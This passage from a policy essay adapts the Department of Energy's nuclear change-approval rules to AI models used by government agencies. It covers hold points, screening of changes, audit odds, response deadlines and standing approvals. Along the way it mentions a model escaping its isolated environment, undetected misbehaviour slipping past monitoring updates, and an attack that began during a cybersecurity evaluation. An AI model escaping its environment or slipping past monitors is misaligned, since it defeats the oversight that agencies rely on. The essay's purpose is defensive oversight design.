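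By the fourth hold point the official has months of records, but refusing sign-off has become harder because the contractor has paid for the training run and three agencies are waiting for the model. A refusal at the first hold point would have disrupted little, but the official had only a forecast then. The official should therefore set the tests and pass marks for all four hold points before the run begins, when nobody yet knows which results would be inconvenient.

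### Three changes to the approved model

After release, the contractor will want to change the model. The Department of Energy's test for an unreviewed safety question is a possible way to decide which changes need a new approval. The department's *Implementation Guide for Use in Addressing Unreviewed Safety Question Requirements* (2022) turns the test into six questions about whether a change could make accidents or equipment failures more likely, more harmful or different in kind.

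The questions are used to determine who may approve a change. If the answer to any of them is yes, the change needs DOE approval. They are not used to determine whether the change is safe, which the contractor should already have established.

Suppose the contractor first wants to train the released model for two more weeks on records of past repairs. This is more like replacing a mechanical control system with a digital one that could fail in a different way, which DOE's guide gives as an example of a possible new malfunction. It is less like maintenance, which in the guide preserves equipment or restores it to its original design. The contractor cannot know how the new version will behave until it has trained it, so it has to answer that a new malfunction is possible. It could do the training under the limits of the second hold point, but it would need approval before giving the new version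 to users.

The contractor next wants to let the model download public software packages. The download tool is not part of any safety system. But DOE warns that moving a drinking-water pipe above the control center for a safety system's motors could create a new way for them to fail. The approved analysis relies on the model's environment being isolated, and downloads would similarly open a path out of it, so the answer is again yes.

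Finally, the contractor wants to expand from 2,000 users to 40,000 without changing the model or its tools. Suppose the approved analysis assumes one serious unauthorized action per million tasks, and each user assigns ten tasks a day. The agencies should then expect one such action every 50 days with 2,000 users, and one every two and a half days with 40,000. The risk per task would be the same, but such actions would be 20 times as frequent.

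If the official had made the tool list and the number of users binding limits, like a nuclear facility's technical safety requirements, the contractor would not need the six questions for the download tool or the extra users. An AI approval could also make the model version a binding limit, leaving the contractor to judge only changes within those limits.

Small changes are harder to control because DOE asks contractors to look for a "discernible" increase in risk, and most safety analyses sort accidents into broad bands of frequency. If ten updates to the monitoring software each raised the rate of undetected misbehavior by 5 percent, reviewers might miss each increase, but the ten together would raise the rate by 63 percent. The contractor should therefore compare each version with the last one the official approved, not with the one before it.

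The order of changes matters too. When a contractor modifies a nuclear facility in stages, DOE expects it to evaluate each intermediate state as well as the end result. An AI developer that updated a model on Monday and its monitor on Wednesday would spend two days running the new model with the old monitor, a combination nobody had analyzed.

### When the contractor screens its own changes

A DOE contractor can end the process before reaching the six questions. It first screens a proposed change by asking whether the change alters the facility or procedures described in the safety analysis, or involves a test that the analysis does not describe. If the change does neither, it needs no further determination. Under DOE's guide, a second qualified person should check the screening but may belong to the same part of the company. The contractor can omit all screened-out changes from its annual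 summary to DOE. DOE may therefore never learn of a wrong screening, whereas a wrong answer to the six questions reaches a federal office within about a year.

DOE has found serious weaknesses in the process. A 2005 headquarters report, quoted in a presentation by the DOE contractors' association EFCOG, attributed most of the deficiencies it found to contractors' reliance on DOE's own guide, which was not fully consistent with Part 830. DOE has since rewritten the guide. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Review of DOE Safety Oversight Effectiveness* (2022) found that DOE relied on contractors' internal assurance systems without enough documented federal assessments to justify doing so.

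An AI contractor would have a stronger motive to screen changes out of review, because a three-week review would take up almost half of a seven-week development cycle. It could also screen out a risky change by mistake. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, mainly frontier reinforcement learning and the internal use of frontier models, and did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools. The attack began in a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

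Random audits would catch only some of the errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a contractor screens out 200 changes in a year and is wrong about five. An official who audits 20 at random has about a 41 percent chance of finding at least one of the five. The contractor should have to send the official a running list of everything it screens out, so that the official can choose suspicious cases to audit. An automatic log could produce the list with little extra work.

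An AI program would also need shorter deadlines for responding to newly discovered safety problems. DOE's guide allows up to seven days to investigate whether a safety analysis might be flawed, and seven more to determine whether the flaw is an unreviewed safety question. That may be reasonable for a problem with a fire door, especially if the contractor restricts work in the meantime. OpenAI's 30-minute limit for resolving a critical alert is much closer to what is needed when a model might be escaping its environment.

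### Keeping review from becoming slow or automatic

Developers could object, with some justification, that so many approvals would cripple the program, or that officials would keep up only by approving everything. A developer that finished a model every seven weeks and needed four approvals for each would request about 30 a year. If each took a team three weeks, two teams could handle them all. But a developer that stopped work to wait for each approval would lose 12 weeks on each model, more than the time between models.

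Treating silence as consent after a deadline would remove the delay, and often the review as well. The Department of Energy already does this for contractors' quality assurance programs. An understaffed AI office might end up granting most of its approvals this way. It would be safer to let the contractor keep using the last approved version while it waits, as PF-4 did. A late decision would then postpone an improvement without shutting down a service, though the delay would still hurt a contractor racing a rival.

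Staged limits would shorten each review because each decision would cover less. The official could approve 200 users in a few days and 2,000 after a month of good records. OpenAI did something similar when it resumed small training runs before the large one, and when it planned to give a few testers access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities before offering it to more defenders. However, staging would delay useful work. OpenAI warned that its safeguards might interrupt legitimate tasks, including defending computer systems. Each successful stage would also make it harder for an official to refuse the next one.

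Another way to save time would be to have federal reviewers work beside the contractor's staff from the start of a training run, reading the logs and watching the tests. They would already know most of the evidence when the contractor submitted its analysis, so a three-week review might take a few days. The government would give up some independence, because reviewers who share an office and a deadline with the contractor may adopt its assumptions. The government could rotate the reviewers and have someone outside the team sign, but both measures would use up some of the time saved. It would also need more of the specialists it already has trouble hiring.

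The official could give standing approvals for routine changes. DOE lets contractors propose "categorical exclusions", classes of change that have no reasonably foreseeable way of creating an unreviewed safety question. Once DOE has approved a class, the contractor can make changes within it without further review, as long as it records which exclusion applies. DOE's examples include changes confined to office areas. For an AI system, the classes might include returning to an earlier approved version, removing a tool or reducing the number of users.

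The official would no longer see those changes before they happened, and a mistake in defining a class would affect every change made under it. For example, returning to an earlier version could bring back a flaw that the contractor had since fixed. Each standing approval should therefore have an expiry date, and should lapse immediately if the contractor trains a more capable model or finds a flaw in the analysis supporting the approval.
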